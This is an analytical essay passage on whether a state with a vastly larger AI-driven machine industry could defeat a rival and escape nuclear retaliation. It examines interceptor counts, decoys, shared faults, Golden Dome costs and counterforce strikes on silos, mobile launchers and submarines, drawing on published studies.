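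Light machines would be easy to ship across an ocean, but heavy vehicles and supplies would be hard. Two million robots of 100 kilograms each weigh 200,000 tonnes, about one shipload for a very large bulk carrier. A hundred thousand vehicles of 20 tonnes each would weigh ten times as much, and continuing shipments of fuel, ammunition and building materials would have to follow. The ships would also be vulnerable to attack. Drake's commentary notes that Ukraine, which has no conventional navy, used unmanned boats and deception to make Russia disperse its Black Sea fleet. A rival with even a modest drone industry could do something similar to an invasion convoy. The first mover could build more ships than the rival could sink, but ships are larger and take longer to build than the weapons that sink them.

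Spare parts would take a growing share of output. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counts repair parts, maintenance, contract services and personnel as costs of operating and supporting a weapon. Of 36 reviews of these costs for US weapon systems in 2023 and 2024, 14 found that the estimates had grown by at least a quarter. Unmanned forces would save most of the personnel costs, but sand, rain and wear damage a robot's joints even in peacetime. If garrison robots lasted two years, a force of 2 million would need a million replacements a year, twice what Epoch AI thinks the present supply chain for humanoids could deliver. A mature machine industry could easily make that many, but it would still have to get them to the right towns.

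The mines and factories the winner captured might also not work. A modern mine depends on a power grid, a railway, a port and hundreds of suppliers, and a war fierce enough to defeat a great power would damage all of these. People disagree about how quickly machines could restart damaged industry. In an online discussion of AI and supply chains, two writers argued about an extreme case in which every human has vanished and a small number of robots must carry on. One thought that the power grid would fail within days and everything else would stop with it, because so much of industry needs constant human attention. Recovery might then take years.

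The other replied that solar panels work for 30 years and computer chips for decades, so a few robots could collect what they needed from abandoned buildings, repair one another and slowly build up. They could even make chips with much simpler and slower machines than today's, since nobody would be competing with them on price. The first writer was mainly concerned about time, and the first mover would have the same concern. It would start with its own industry at home instead of scraps, but if it had counted on captured mines to keep its factories doubling, a delay of a few years would mean several fewer doublings.

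## What missile defence would have to achieve

A first mover that could defeat its rival's army and hold its territory would still have to survive the rival's nuclear missiles. Intercepting the missiles in flight depends more directly on industrial output than any other way of surviving them.

As Gubrud noted, a defence against nuclear missiles has to be nearly perfect. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists and engineers, estimates that a single warhead exploding over a major American city could kill a million people.

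### The three phases of flight

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fired from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston, some 11,000 kilometres away. A defence can try to intercept it in any of the three phases of its flight.

During the boost phase, a missile's engines burn for three to five minutes. The missile is large, still fairly slow, and bright enough for satellites to see. It is also still carrying all its warheads and decoys, so one hit can stop them all. But the defender has to detect the launch, work out where the missile is going and get an interceptor to it before the engines stop. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) gives the example of a Soviet-era SS-18 hit just before it releases the last of its ten warheads, when the other nine are already on their way. An earlier hit may leave a warhead intact but too slow to reach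 its target, so that it lands on another country.

The mid-course phase begins when the engines stop. The warheads then coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, along with the last rocket stage, loose debris and any decoys. This may be enough time for several interception attempts, and ground-based interceptors can cover a very large area. The difficulty is telling which objects are warheads.

In the terminal phase, which lasts less than a minute, everything falls back into the atmosphere. Air slows light decoys much more than heavy warheads, which makes them easier to tell apart, but only an interceptor close to the target can arrive in time. The US Army's THAAD system, for example, has a range of about 200 kilometres and is designed to protect areas the size of a military base from shorter-range missiles.

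A state with enough factories could put terminal interceptors around every city. But interceptors around one city cannot protect another, and the attacker chooses the targets. If a rival with 1,000 warheads could aim 50 of them at any one of 100 cities, each city would need enough interceptors to stop 50 warheads, and the country would need enough to stop 5,000.

### Decoys

Space has no air to slow a light object down, so a balloon follows the same path as a warhead. An attacker can make balloons that look like warheads to radar and infrared sensors. It can also put the warhead inside a balloon and release empty ones beside it, so the defender no longer knows what a warhead should look like. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1999 that Russia and China had been working on such countermeasures for decades and would probably be willing to sell them.

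The interceptor's kill vehicle, the part that steers itself into the target, first detects the objects as points of light about a minute before impact and can't make out their shapes until the last few seconds. Ground-based radars can observe them for longer, but a nuclear explosion in space would interfere with the radars. According to the American Physical Society, a one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres would create a region of ionised gas more than 400 kilometres across, and radars would have difficulty tracking anything behind it.

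If a defender can't pick out the warheads, it has to shoot at everything.

### How many interceptors

Suppose that a rival launches *W* warheads, that the defender fires *n* interceptors at each, and that each interceptor has a probability *p* of hitting, independently of the others. A warhead gets through only if all *n* interceptors miss, so the chance that none of the warheads gets through is

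$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^n\right)^W$$

To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all of 1,000 warheads with interceptors that hit half the time, a defender has to fire 14 interceptors at each warhead, or 14,000 in total. Thirteen at each would give a chance of only 88.5 per cent. If the number of warheads doubles, the defender needs only one more shot at each to keep the same chance. Fourteen at each would still meet the 90 per cent target against the 1,600 or so warheads on Russia's missiles.

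Decoys make a much bigger difference. If ten indistinguishable decoys accompany each warhead, the defender has to fire 14 shots at each of 11,000 objects, or 154,000 in all. The table gives the requirement for interceptors of different quality.

| Chance that one shot hits | Shots per object | Interceptors, no decoys | Interceptors, ten decoys per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26 | 26,000 | 286,000 |
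| 50% | 14 | 14,000 | 154,000 |
| 80% | 6 | 6,000 | 66,000 |
| 90% | 4 | 4,000 | 44,000 |

A state that now makes 100 interceptors a year would have to double its output about eleven times to make 154,000 a year. If output doubled every year, building a stock of 154,000 would also take about eleven years. If output doubled every month, building that stock would take a little over a year.

Aschenbrenner claims that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes this claim as one argument for the view that the first state with superintelligence will overpower all the others. By the numbers above, a few thousand interceptors for each missile would be enough if interceptors really did miss independently of one another. A missile with ten warheads and ten decoys for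 each warhead would release 110 objects, and firing 14 interceptors at each object would take 1,540.

A defender would need fewer interceptors if it saw the result of each shot before firing the next. With interceptors that hit half the time, each object would take two shots on average, so 11,000 objects would take some 22,000 interceptors instead of 154,000. But the defender would have only 20 to 30 minutes, and a few of the objects would need ten or more shots. The Missile Defense Agency, which develops American missile defences, has never tried this method in a test of its main system.

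The first mover would also need fewer interceptors if it were willing to accept some nuclear explosions on its territory. Firing seven interceptors at each of 1,000 warheads would halve the number needed, and about eight warheads would get through.

### Faults that interceptors share

The formula treats every miss as separate bad luck, like a coin coming up tails. But interceptors of the same design have the same sensors and software, and many of them rely on the same radars. A common-mode failure is one fault that makes many of them fail together. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a fault that disables the whole defence, the chance of stopping everything becomes

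$$P = 0.95\left(1-(1-p)^n\right)^W$$

The chance of success can never exceed 95 per cent, however many interceptors the state builds. With 1,000 warheads and 14 shots at each, it falls from 94 to 89 per cent. A fifteenth shot at each raises it to 92 per cent.

The 5 per cent figure is illustrative, and a defence that has never faced a real attack could easily do worse. Over 15 years the Missile Defense Agency made seven major attempts to fix the kill vehicle on its main interceptor. It cancelled the most recent one in 2019 after serious technical problems and after the cost had tripled.

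Mass production could make shared faults more common, because every copy from a production line has the same design errors. If one AI system designed the interceptors, the radars and the software, it might also make the same mistake in all three. A rich state could reduce this risk by building two complete defences of different design. If each had a 5 per cent chance of failing, for unrelated reasons, the chance of both failing would be 1 in 400. The two would need different ways of telling warheads from decoys as well as different rockets, because a decoy that looked exactly like a warhead in infrared would defeat both if both relied on infrared.

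Tests find some shared faults. A defect that appeared every time would show up in the first test, but random failures of the whole system take longer to rule out. To be 95 per cent confident that they occur in fewer than one attack in 20, a state would need 59 successful tests of the whole system in a row. American intercept tests cost between $200 million and $300 million each, so 59 would cost about $12 billion to $18 billion. A state with a large machine industry could afford that, but it couldn't test against its rival's real decoys, which the rival would keep secret, or rehearse intercepting hundreds of warheads during a nuclear war.

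### The test record

The United States has deployed only one system to protect its mainland from ICBMs, Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD). It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, which cost about $70 million each. By the American Physical Society's count, the interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests after 1999, so a hit probability of one half is close to their test record.

The test conditions were favourable. Only two of the tests used a target that imitated an ICBM warhead, and none involved several missiles at once. The organisers timed every successful test so that the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. Any decoys they included were much brighter or dimmer than the warhead, and they programmed the interceptor to use the difference. In a real attack, the operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead.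 At four each, the 44 interceptors would be enough for 11 objects, such as one warhead and ten decoys.

The Missile Defense Agency disputes the physicists' low opinion of its work. *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (Breaking Defense, 2022) reports that, after the first edition of the study, the agency pointed to recent successes and a positive report from the Pentagon's test office. That office believes the complete system can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. This doesn't really contradict the physicists, who also think the system may have some capability against the simplest threats. Neither assessment gives much reason to expect it to stop an attack by a great power.

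Defences against shorter-range weapons have done better. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* cites a claimed success rate of 80 to 90 per cent for Israel's Iron Dome against short-range rockets, but cautions that this is not evidence that a national shield would work. The American Physical Society cites an analysis in which Israeli and American defences stopped 60 to 80 per cent of the medium-range ballistic missiles in an Iranian attack. Aschenbrenner quotes a much higher figure of 99 per cent, but it also counts slow drones. The Iranian missiles flew at about 3 kilometres a second, while an ICBM warhead travels at more than 7.

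### Why interceptors in orbit have to cover the globe

Decoys are a strong reason to attack missiles in the boost phase, before they can release any. But an interceptor has to start close to the launch site to arrive in time. Interceptors on ships in the Sea of Japan might just be able to reach some North Korean missiles. None launched from a ship or foreign base could reach a missile in time if its silo were deep inside Russia or China, so the interceptors would have to be in orbit.

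A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half while the Earth turns beneath it, so it can't stay above one place. To keep an interceptor near a given launch site at all times, a defender needs satellites all the way round the world, and nearly all of them are out of reach at any one time. Analysts call the share within reach the absentee ratio, and Lair and colleagues use it to estimate how many satellites a defence needs.

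In simplified form, an interceptor with speed *v* that leaves its satellite at a time *t*<sub>r</sub> after the missile's launch, and has to hit it by a time *t*<sub>b</sub>, can travel a distance

$$r = v\,(t_b - t_r)$$

The area an interceptor can reach grows with the square of *r*, the distance it can cover. The number of interceptors needed in orbit is therefore proportional to *m*/*r*<sup>2</sup>, where *m* is the number of missiles the rival launches together from one region. Halving *r* quadruples the number needed.

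The best-known figure for such a system is 1,600 interceptors for one missile. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay about AI and nuclear deterrence, says the United States would need more than that to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18. The figure comes from the American Physical Society's 2025 study, which gives it as the minimum for a defence that fires automatically. Allowing 30 seconds to decide whether to fire raises the minimum to 3,600.

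The Hwasong-18 is a solid-fuelled missile whose engines burn for about 170 seconds. The study assumes that sensors detect it 30 seconds after launch and that computers work out its course in another 15. The interceptor then accelerates at ten times the force of gravity to 4 kilometres a second and must hit the missile within 165 seconds of the missile's launch. This gives it two minutes and a reach of about 400 kilometres. The study spreads the satellites evenly over orbits inclined at 45 degrees and leaves Alaska and some northern cities undefended. It also assumes that every interceptor works and that North Korea uses no countermeasures. Most of these assumptions favour the defender, so "reliably" overstates what 1,600 interceptors could do.

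The same method gives 400 interceptors for the older Hwasong-15, which burns for 289 seconds, so an interceptor can reach it from about twice as far away. For four Hwasong-15s launched together, it again gives 1,600. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) reported that an earlier study by the society had also put the minimum for a working system at 1,600, when supporters were promising one with 300 to 600. An interceptor count therefore means little without the type and number of missiles it is based on.

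Stopping ten Hwasong-18s launched together would take about 16,000 interceptors, or 36,000 if the defender is allowed half a minute to decide whether to fire. Missiles launched more than 200 seconds apart are easier to stop, because new satellites have moved into position by then. If the requirement keeps growing in proportion, stopping 100 such missiles launched together from one region would take 160,000 interceptors. The study estimates that each interceptor and its satellite would weigh about 600 kilograms, which gives a total of 96,000 tonnes. SpaceX's Starship could carry that in 960 flights if each took the 100 tonnes that Elon Musk expects. This is far more than anyone has put into orbit so far (Starlink, the largest constellation, has a little over 10,000 satellites), but an economy many times the present size could do it.

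The rival can increase the number of interceptors needed by building missiles that burn for less time. In 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin argued that the Soviet Union could make missiles that burned for only 100 seconds if it accepted a smaller payload. Under the study's other assumptions, and allowing for the time an interceptor takes to reach full speed, defending against each of these missiles would take roughly ten times as many interceptors as defending against a Hwasong-18.

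Early supporters of orbital defence were too optimistic about how much time interceptors would have. Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, whose 1990 method Lair and colleagues adopt, allowed 600 seconds for an SS-18 to burn its fuel and release its warheads. Lair and colleagues calculate that the missile's engines stop after 245 to 264 seconds. If interceptors are released half a minute after the missile launches, a defence that has to strike before the engines stop needs six or seven times as many satellites as one that has the full 600 seconds.

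### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a national missile defence, now called Golden Dome, that may include such satellites. The Pentagon has not published a full design, so the Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates the cost of a hypothetical system that would fit the president's order. That system has four layers of interceptors, one in space and three on the surface, and would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. *Golden Dome Tracker* (Host, 2026) mentions a possible cost of $3.6 trillion over the same period. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts its cost at about $185 billion through 2035.

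The space layer accounts for $743 billion of CBO's total. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, it would have 7,800 interceptors and could engage ten ICBMs at once, with two shots at each. The satellites would average $22 million each. Thin air at their altitude would drag them down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take about 30,000 satellites. Launches make up less than 5 per cent of the cost, so cheaper satellites would save much more than cheaper rockets.

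CBO's 7,800 interceptors are less than half the 16,000 that the physicists estimate are needed for ten Hwasong-18s, even though CBO allows two shots at each missile. Lair and colleagues infer that CBO assumed the system could fire interceptors within about 15 seconds of a missile's launch. They think this would require a breakthrough in sensors, leave almost no time for a decision, and might lead the system to attack a peaceful space launch.

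CBO also warns that Russia or China could overwhelm its hypothetical system with their existing forces. The actual programme has begun with a smaller first stage, due in 2028, which according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* will mostly connect existing equipment to deter a limited attack by a state such as North Korea or a strike aimed at killing American leaders. A second stage, due in 2035, would add new sensors and weapons such as lasers. According to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026), Guetlein told Congress in April 2026 that the final design might not include interceptors in space because of their cost.

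Development is going ahead all the same. The Space Force has given 12 companies contracts worth a combined $3.2 billion for work on orbital interceptors, and it plans flight demonstrations in 2027 (Jamison, 2026, *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*). In July it ordered 36 missile-tracking satellites for up to $1.75 billion (Dinner, 2026). Congress had provided roughly $22.9 billion for Golden Dome by April, and by August the programme had committed 90 per cent of its funding (Aerospace America, 2026, *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says*).

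Existing production lines better indicate where a first mover would start. The SM-3, an interceptor that the US Navy fires from ships, costs about $28 million. In October 2026 the Missile Defense Agency gave Raytheon, which makes the SM-3, a contract worth up to $6.3 billion for one version, with work running to 2034. The Vanguard USA's *Raytheon wins multiyear SM-3 Block IB deal worth up to $6.3B* notes that the government has not said how many interceptors it will get. At $28 million each, the money would buy fewer than 230 in eight years. CBO estimates that fighting against Iran has used up between half and two-thirds of the combined American stock of four interceptor types since June 2025, and that rebuilding it could take at least five years. A starting rate of 100 a year is therefore generous for this kind of interceptor.

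### The price of an interceptor and the price of a warhead

A rival can respond to missile defence by building more missiles, and at present that is far cheaper than stopping them. The American Physical Society puts the cost of an extra ICBM at about $20 million and estimates that expanding a defence in orbit to counter it would cost roughly 1,000 times as much.

The gap is smaller for mid-course interceptors on the ground, and a formula shows how cheap they would have to become. If an extra missile with one warhead costs the rival *C*, and it carries *D* decoys that cost almost nothing, the defender can match it at equal cost only if an interceptor costs no more than

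$$\frac{C}{n\,(1+D)}$$

With *C* at $20 million and 14 shots at each object, the break-even price per interceptor is $1.4 million without decoys and $130,000 with ten decoys. An SM-3 costs more than 200 times the lower figure. If each doubling of production cut the price by a fifth, as 80,000 Hours assumed for robots, eleven doublings would bring an SM-3 down to about $2.4 million, still 18 times the break-even price with ten decoys.

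But a first mover doesn't have to break even, because a big enough lead in production can make up for a very unfavourable price. If both states spend the same share of their output, a first mover with an economy 18 times as large can spend 18 times as much as its rival. That takes a lead of a little over four doublings. The physicists' cost comparison is therefore a strong argument against missile defence between states of similar size, but a weaker one against this scenario.

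The rival has cheaper options than building new missiles. Loading stored warheads onto missiles with spare room would cost Russia much less than $20 million each, and adding decoys, such as balloons, would cost less still. Going from ten decoys per warhead to 100 would give the first mover about nine times as many objects to shoot at. It would then need about nine times as many interceptors, which would take roughly three more doublings. If the rival has automated factories of its own, its missiles would also get cheaper.

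Stored warheads and extra decoys don't help the rival in the boost phase, because they are all still on the missile, so it has to build more missiles or faster ones. But the defender starts with much higher costs. If it needs 1,600 interceptors for each Hwasong-18 launched in the same salvo, the break-even price of an interceptor in orbit is $12,500, a little less than the price of Unitree's child-sized humanoid robot. The defender would also have to replace each interceptor every five years.

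Building the defence takes time as well as money. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate for Golden Dome was three years, long enough for a rival to enlarge its arsenal or sabotage the project. A self-replicating machine industry might build the defence much faster.

### What mass production would leave unsolved

A self-replicating industry could solve the problems of number and cost if it were far enough ahead of its rival. No present government could build the stocks of 154,000 interceptors on the ground or 160,000 in orbit, but an industry that had grown a thousandfold could. The harder problems are those that more interceptors would do little to solve.

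More industrial output would only partly solve the problem of discrimination, which means telling warheads from decoys. A defender with enough output could shoot at everything, or launch many more sensors to watch each object from several sides. AI might also learn to notice small differences in how a balloon decoy and a warhead move or cool. But it can use only the differences that sensors detect, and the rival could use AI to design decoys that hide them. Nobody outside the governments concerned knows how good the best decoys are now, let alone how good they would be after years of this competition.

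More satellites would not remove the limit on reaction time. They shorten the distance that an interceptor has to fly, but they don't make a missile burn for longer or show up sooner through cloud. Unlike a country at peace, the first mover would choose when the war begins, so it could set the defence to fire automatically for a few days around that time and accept the risk of shooting down a weather satellite by mistake. On the physicists' figures, this would reduce the number of interceptors needed against solid-fuelled missiles by more than half. It would help little if the rival struck first.

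Shared faults would remain the largest source of risk. With 14 independent shots at each of 1,000 warheads, random misses would let through an average of 0.06 warheads. A 5 per cent chance that a shared fault disables the whole defence would add an average of 50, and doubling the number of interceptors would not reduce that figure. The first mover could reduce it only by destroying many of the warheads before launch or by making shared faults less likely. It could never fully check before a war that it had done the latter.

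## Destroying the arsenal first, and nuclear weapons that bypass missile defence

A first mover has fewer missiles to intercept if it destroys some of them on the ground. Most accounts of how a state might escape nuclear retaliation therefore begin with a counterforce strike and use missile defence to intercept whatever the strike misses.

### Why a strike and a defence go together

Suppose that a rival has 600 warheads, which is the number that Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate for China. A strike destroys 95 per cent of them and leaves 30. If the defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each of these, three get through on average, and the chance that none does is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance that none gets through, the leakage *ℓ* has to satisfy

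$$(1-\ell)^{30} = 0.9$$

which gives about 0.35 per cent. The defence can afford to miss only one warhead in 285.

That target is hard to meet, but it would be far harder without the strike. The table shows what is needed for a 90 per cent chance of stopping everything, again assuming ten decoys per warhead and interceptors that hit half the time.

| Destroyed before launch | Warheads left | Leakage allowed | Interceptors needed |
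|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 0.018% | 85,800 |
| 80% | 120 | 0.09% | 14,520 |
| 95% | 30 | 0.35% | 2,970 |
| 99% | 6 | 1.7% | 396 |

A state that made 100 interceptors in the first year and doubled its output every year would have 2,970 after five years and 85,800 after ten. Striking the arsenal first also limits the harm from a fault shared by all the interceptors. A 5 per cent chance of total failure adds an average of 30 explosions if all 600 warheads are launched, but only 1.5 if the strike leaves 30 to launch.

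These averages make the strike look safer for the attacker than it is, because surviving warheads come in batches. An American missile submarine carries about 80 warheads. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of finding each of ten submarines has only a 60 per cent chance of finding them all, and one missed submarine could launch more warheads than the 30 in the example. The strike also has to work the first time, within minutes, and it starts a nuclear war even if the defence then fails.

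### Pimpale's argument about cost

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a wide lead in AI could make such a strike feasible by the mid-2030s. He lists six things an attacker must do: keep the rival from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. He thinks attackers have failed to meet these requirements because doing so was too expensive, not because it is physically impossible.

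Pimpale argues that AI could reverse the price advantage that missiles have over interceptors. In his example, the price of an interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000, while a rival without such AI still pays $1 million for a missile. He expects AI to take over the design, testing, paperwork and project management that make military equipment expensive, so his argument does not rely on robots.

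The company accounts Pimpale cites support a smaller saving. At the American rocket makers Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and administration take up roughly half to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall to between a half and a third of what they are now. A tenfold fall would also require cutting the remaining costs by 70 to 80 per cent. Some of these are also for office work, but the rest are for materials, welding and assembly. A self-replicating industry could make those cheap too, and so provide the rest of the saving Pimpale's argument needs, but this assumes much more about what machines can do.

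In a longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that 100,000 interceptors in orbit might cost about $20 billion, including launches. He assumes each interceptor costs about $100,000, whereas the satellites in the Congressional Budget Office's hypothetical system average $22 million. Even at his price, he thinks defence against an intact arsenal is "probably still implausible", but he considers defence against a few dozen surviving missiles plausible after three to five years of construction. How good the defence must be therefore depends on how well the attacker can find and destroy each part of the rival's forces.

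### Silos

In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made an influential case that destroying a nuclear arsenal first is getting easier. States protect nuclear weapons by hardening them against attack, hiding them, and having many of them. Lieber and Press argue that accurate missiles can destroy hardened weapons, that better sensors can find hidden ones, and that cuts since the Cold War have left fewer targets.

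Their strongest evidence is their estimate that a warhead from an American submarine now has about a 90 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo, up from about 9 per cent in 1985. China has about 320 silos, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). If an attacker aimed two warheads at each, about three silos would survive at the present accuracy, compared with about 265 at the 1985 accuracy. Better accuracy also allows smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks these could reduce the deaths from a strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would make a strike easier for leaders to contemplate.

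Silos still have some value to a rival that stores most of its warheads elsewhere. An attacker that does not know which silos are empty has to target them all. The rival can also launch missiles from its loaded silos before the attack arrives. But Pimpale estimates that missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in about ten minutes, less than the 15 or more that leaders would need to assess an attack and order a response. If Chinese satellites can get an alert to a command centre within four minutes, as the Pentagon believes, China's leaders would have about six minutes to decide. More factories would give an attacker more weapons but would not make it more certain of surprising its rival.

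In 2018, Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald, two physicists at MIT, accepted the point about accuracy but thought it mattered little. They wrote that strategists had known for decades that silos were vulnerable, and that only the United States and Russia kept a large share of their weapons in them. China has since built most of its silos, so the point about accuracy now applies to China too. Carr and MacDonald also gave a more general answer, which still holds: states put weapons on trucks, submarines and aircraft because they do not trust silos to survive.

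### Mobile launchers

China and Russia carry some of their long-range missiles on large trucks. In peacetime the trucks mostly stay in garrisons whose locations an attacker knows, so a surprise attack could treat them as fixed targets. Once they disperse, the attacker has to track them. A truck travelling at up to 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 2,800 square kilometres half an hour after a satellite last saw it. If a satellite passed every minute, that area would shrink to about three square kilometres.

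Radar satellites currently pass over a given region about every 30 minutes, according to Pimpale. He thinks a constellation that watches a whole country continuously is possible with present technology, and the United States plans to launch the first satellites of a new tracking system in 2028. Such a constellation needs only better production, so mobile launchers are among the forces a machine industry would threaten most.

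But hiding trucks is also cheap. Pimpale expects that within a few months a defender could cover remote roads with metal mesh and cloth, which would block radar and cameras, and send out decoy trucks. If 100 launchers each had nine convincing decoys, the attacker would face 1,000 targets. A very productive attacker could try to hit them all, but it would need enough fast weapons in range at the same moment. Pimpale expects this competition to push the defender into sealed tunnels so expensive that the launchers lose their original advantage of being cheap and free to roam. The rival would have to spend more, but its missiles might still survive, and if they did, they would deter an attack just as well.

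Carr and MacDonald complained that Lieber and Press had listed improvements in sensors without comparing them with improvements in hiding. Lieber and Press replied that countermeasures work, but that rich and technically advanced countries can afford better ones. Their argument makes the outcome depend on relative wealth, which an industrial explosion would change.

### Submarines

Submarines at sea are the hardest forces to destroy. Alvin Saperstein, a physicist at Wayne State University, objected that Lieber and Press had shown no significant threat to missile submarines, and thought the known laws of physics would continue to protect them. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, also found no technically valid basis for applying the argument to the American fleet. In reply to Saperstein, Lieber and Press pointed out that the United States had trailed every deployed Soviet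 missile submarine during parts of the Cold War. This shows that submarines are not inherently safe, but it is weak evidence about today's submarines. Pimpale thinks the United States has probably lost the ability to trail all of Russia's or China's deployed missile submarines.

Pimpale considers several ways of regaining the ability to find submarines. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a submarine near the surface, lasers can penetrate some way into clear water, and magnetic sensors can detect a hull at close range. Each method has limits, such as cloud, sea ice or depth, and he concludes that only a combination could work. He thinks a leading state with strong enough AI could build such a system in two to four years. He cites an analysis by Stefanick, who expects the next 20 years of technology to help submarines more than those hunting them. Pimpale responds that one side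 might have AI that the other lacks.

A machine industry could also search more crudely, by building enough underwater drones to cover all the water where submarines might be. If each drone could detect a submarine 6 kilometres away, the range Pimpale reports for a Chinese magnetic detector, it could watch about 113 square kilometres. Covering the world's 360 million square kilometres of ocean would then take about 3.2 million drones, while a sea the size of the South China Sea would take about 31,000. The size of the search area matters because Russian and Chinese submarines patrol mainly in protected waters near home, while American ones spread out across the deep ocean.

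Those drones would need power for months and some way to report through seawater, which blocks most radio signals. The rival's navy would remove the ones it found and would probably treat the search as preparation for an attack. The rival could also build drones that imitate submarines. An industry that has grown enormously could search on this scale, but the search would be about as hard to keep secret as a national missile defence.

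In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, which would bring a century of progress by 2040. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first went to sea, sensing science would already be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

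The tenfold figure is an assumption, not a forecast. Pruet and colleagues note that AI has not yet produced a confirmed breakthrough in the superconductors that would make magnetic detectors more practical. They also quote sceptics who think AI might slow science down by making flawed theories more useful. The submarine example is better evidence of a difference in timescales. Pimpale allows at least five to seven years to bring a new submarine into service, even if AI does nearly all the design work, but only a year or two for new satellites. A fleet could therefore be vulnerable for several years before its owner redesigned it.

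### Bombers, command networks and simple weapons

Bombers are easy to destroy on the ground, so they deter only if they get enough warning to take off. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian strategic bombers at several bases with small drones hidden in lorries inside Russia. This was the closest any attack had come to Aschenbrenner's idea of drone swarms that sabotage nuclear forces from within, but it destroyed aircraft parked in the open and did not hit silos or submarines. A rival can protect its bombers by sheltering them, scattering them or keeping some in the air, though this is expensive.

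An attacker could also try to prevent the order to retaliate. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that command networks have too many backup people and channels for this to work outright. Even a wave of assassinations and a shutdown of the internet would leave some ways to send the order. According to the essay, an attacker could more realistically gain a few minutes or hours to hunt for the remaining weapons. Pimpale agrees that killing the leadership would delay retaliation without preventing it, and points out that it would also kill the people who could surrender. A government that had lost most of its weapons but kept its cities might well prefer to negotiate.

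The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), a commentary published by the Institute for Law and AI, that nuclear forces are too simple to disable by clever means. They point out that the first nuclear weapons contained no computers and that missiles can fly with 1950s technology. The weapons are not on a network, so nobody can hack them directly. Physics also limits how far away a submarine can be heard through churning water. Goldstein and Salib accept that AI might attack the systems that transmit launch orders, and claim only that success is far from obvious.

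Building missiles without computers protects them well against a software attack. It protects them less well against the industrial route, because enough machines may still be able to find and hit them. Simple weapons are also easy to build in large numbers, which helps the rival by giving the attacker more targets to destroy.

### Weapons that do not arrive by ballistic missile

The scenario assumes that the first mover's defence is complete, in that it covers every route by which a nuclear weapon could arrive. To find the average number of warheads that arrive, one has to apply the earlier formula to each route *i*, with its own number of warheads, share destroyed and leakage, and add up the results:

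$$\sum_i N_i\,(1-d_i)\,\ell_i$$

In the earlier example, 30 ballistic missile warheads survived, and a leakage of 0.35 per cent let through an average of 0.1 warheads. If the rival also had 20 warheads on low-flying missiles, and half of them survived the strike and half of those got through, five would arrive. The low-flying missiles would carry only three per cent of the arsenal but do nearly all the damage, and no number of interceptors in space would change that.

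The two main kinds of low-flying weapon are hypersonic gliders and cruise missiles. Hypersonic gliders ride into space on a rocket and then manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere, so interceptors in orbit might still hit them while the rocket burns. Cruise missiles stay in the atmosphere for their whole flight and can approach close to the ground, where distant radars cannot detect them. Defending against these requires sensors and short-range interceptors around every city. A mass-producing state could build this defence, but would need it in addition to the one in space.

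Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to attack coasts. Pimpale does not regard it as a major threat, because it can reach only coastal targets and he thinks ordinary torpedoes could catch it once sensors near important ports had detected it. A first mover able to find the rival's submarines should be able to find Poseidon too. In October 2025 Vladimir Putin announced successful tests of Poseidon and of Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile designed to fly extremely long distances. There is little independent evidence of how well either works.

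A rival might smuggle nuclear weapons into the first mover's territory, or hide them there years beforehand. Interceptors can't stop a bomb that is already in its target city. But each additional weapon makes discovery more likely, and a discovery in peacetime could start the war that the weapons were supposed to prevent. To deter the first mover, the rival would also have to reveal that the weapons existed, which would set off a search. A believable hint might therefore work best, although the rival could never be sure that the first mover had believed it.

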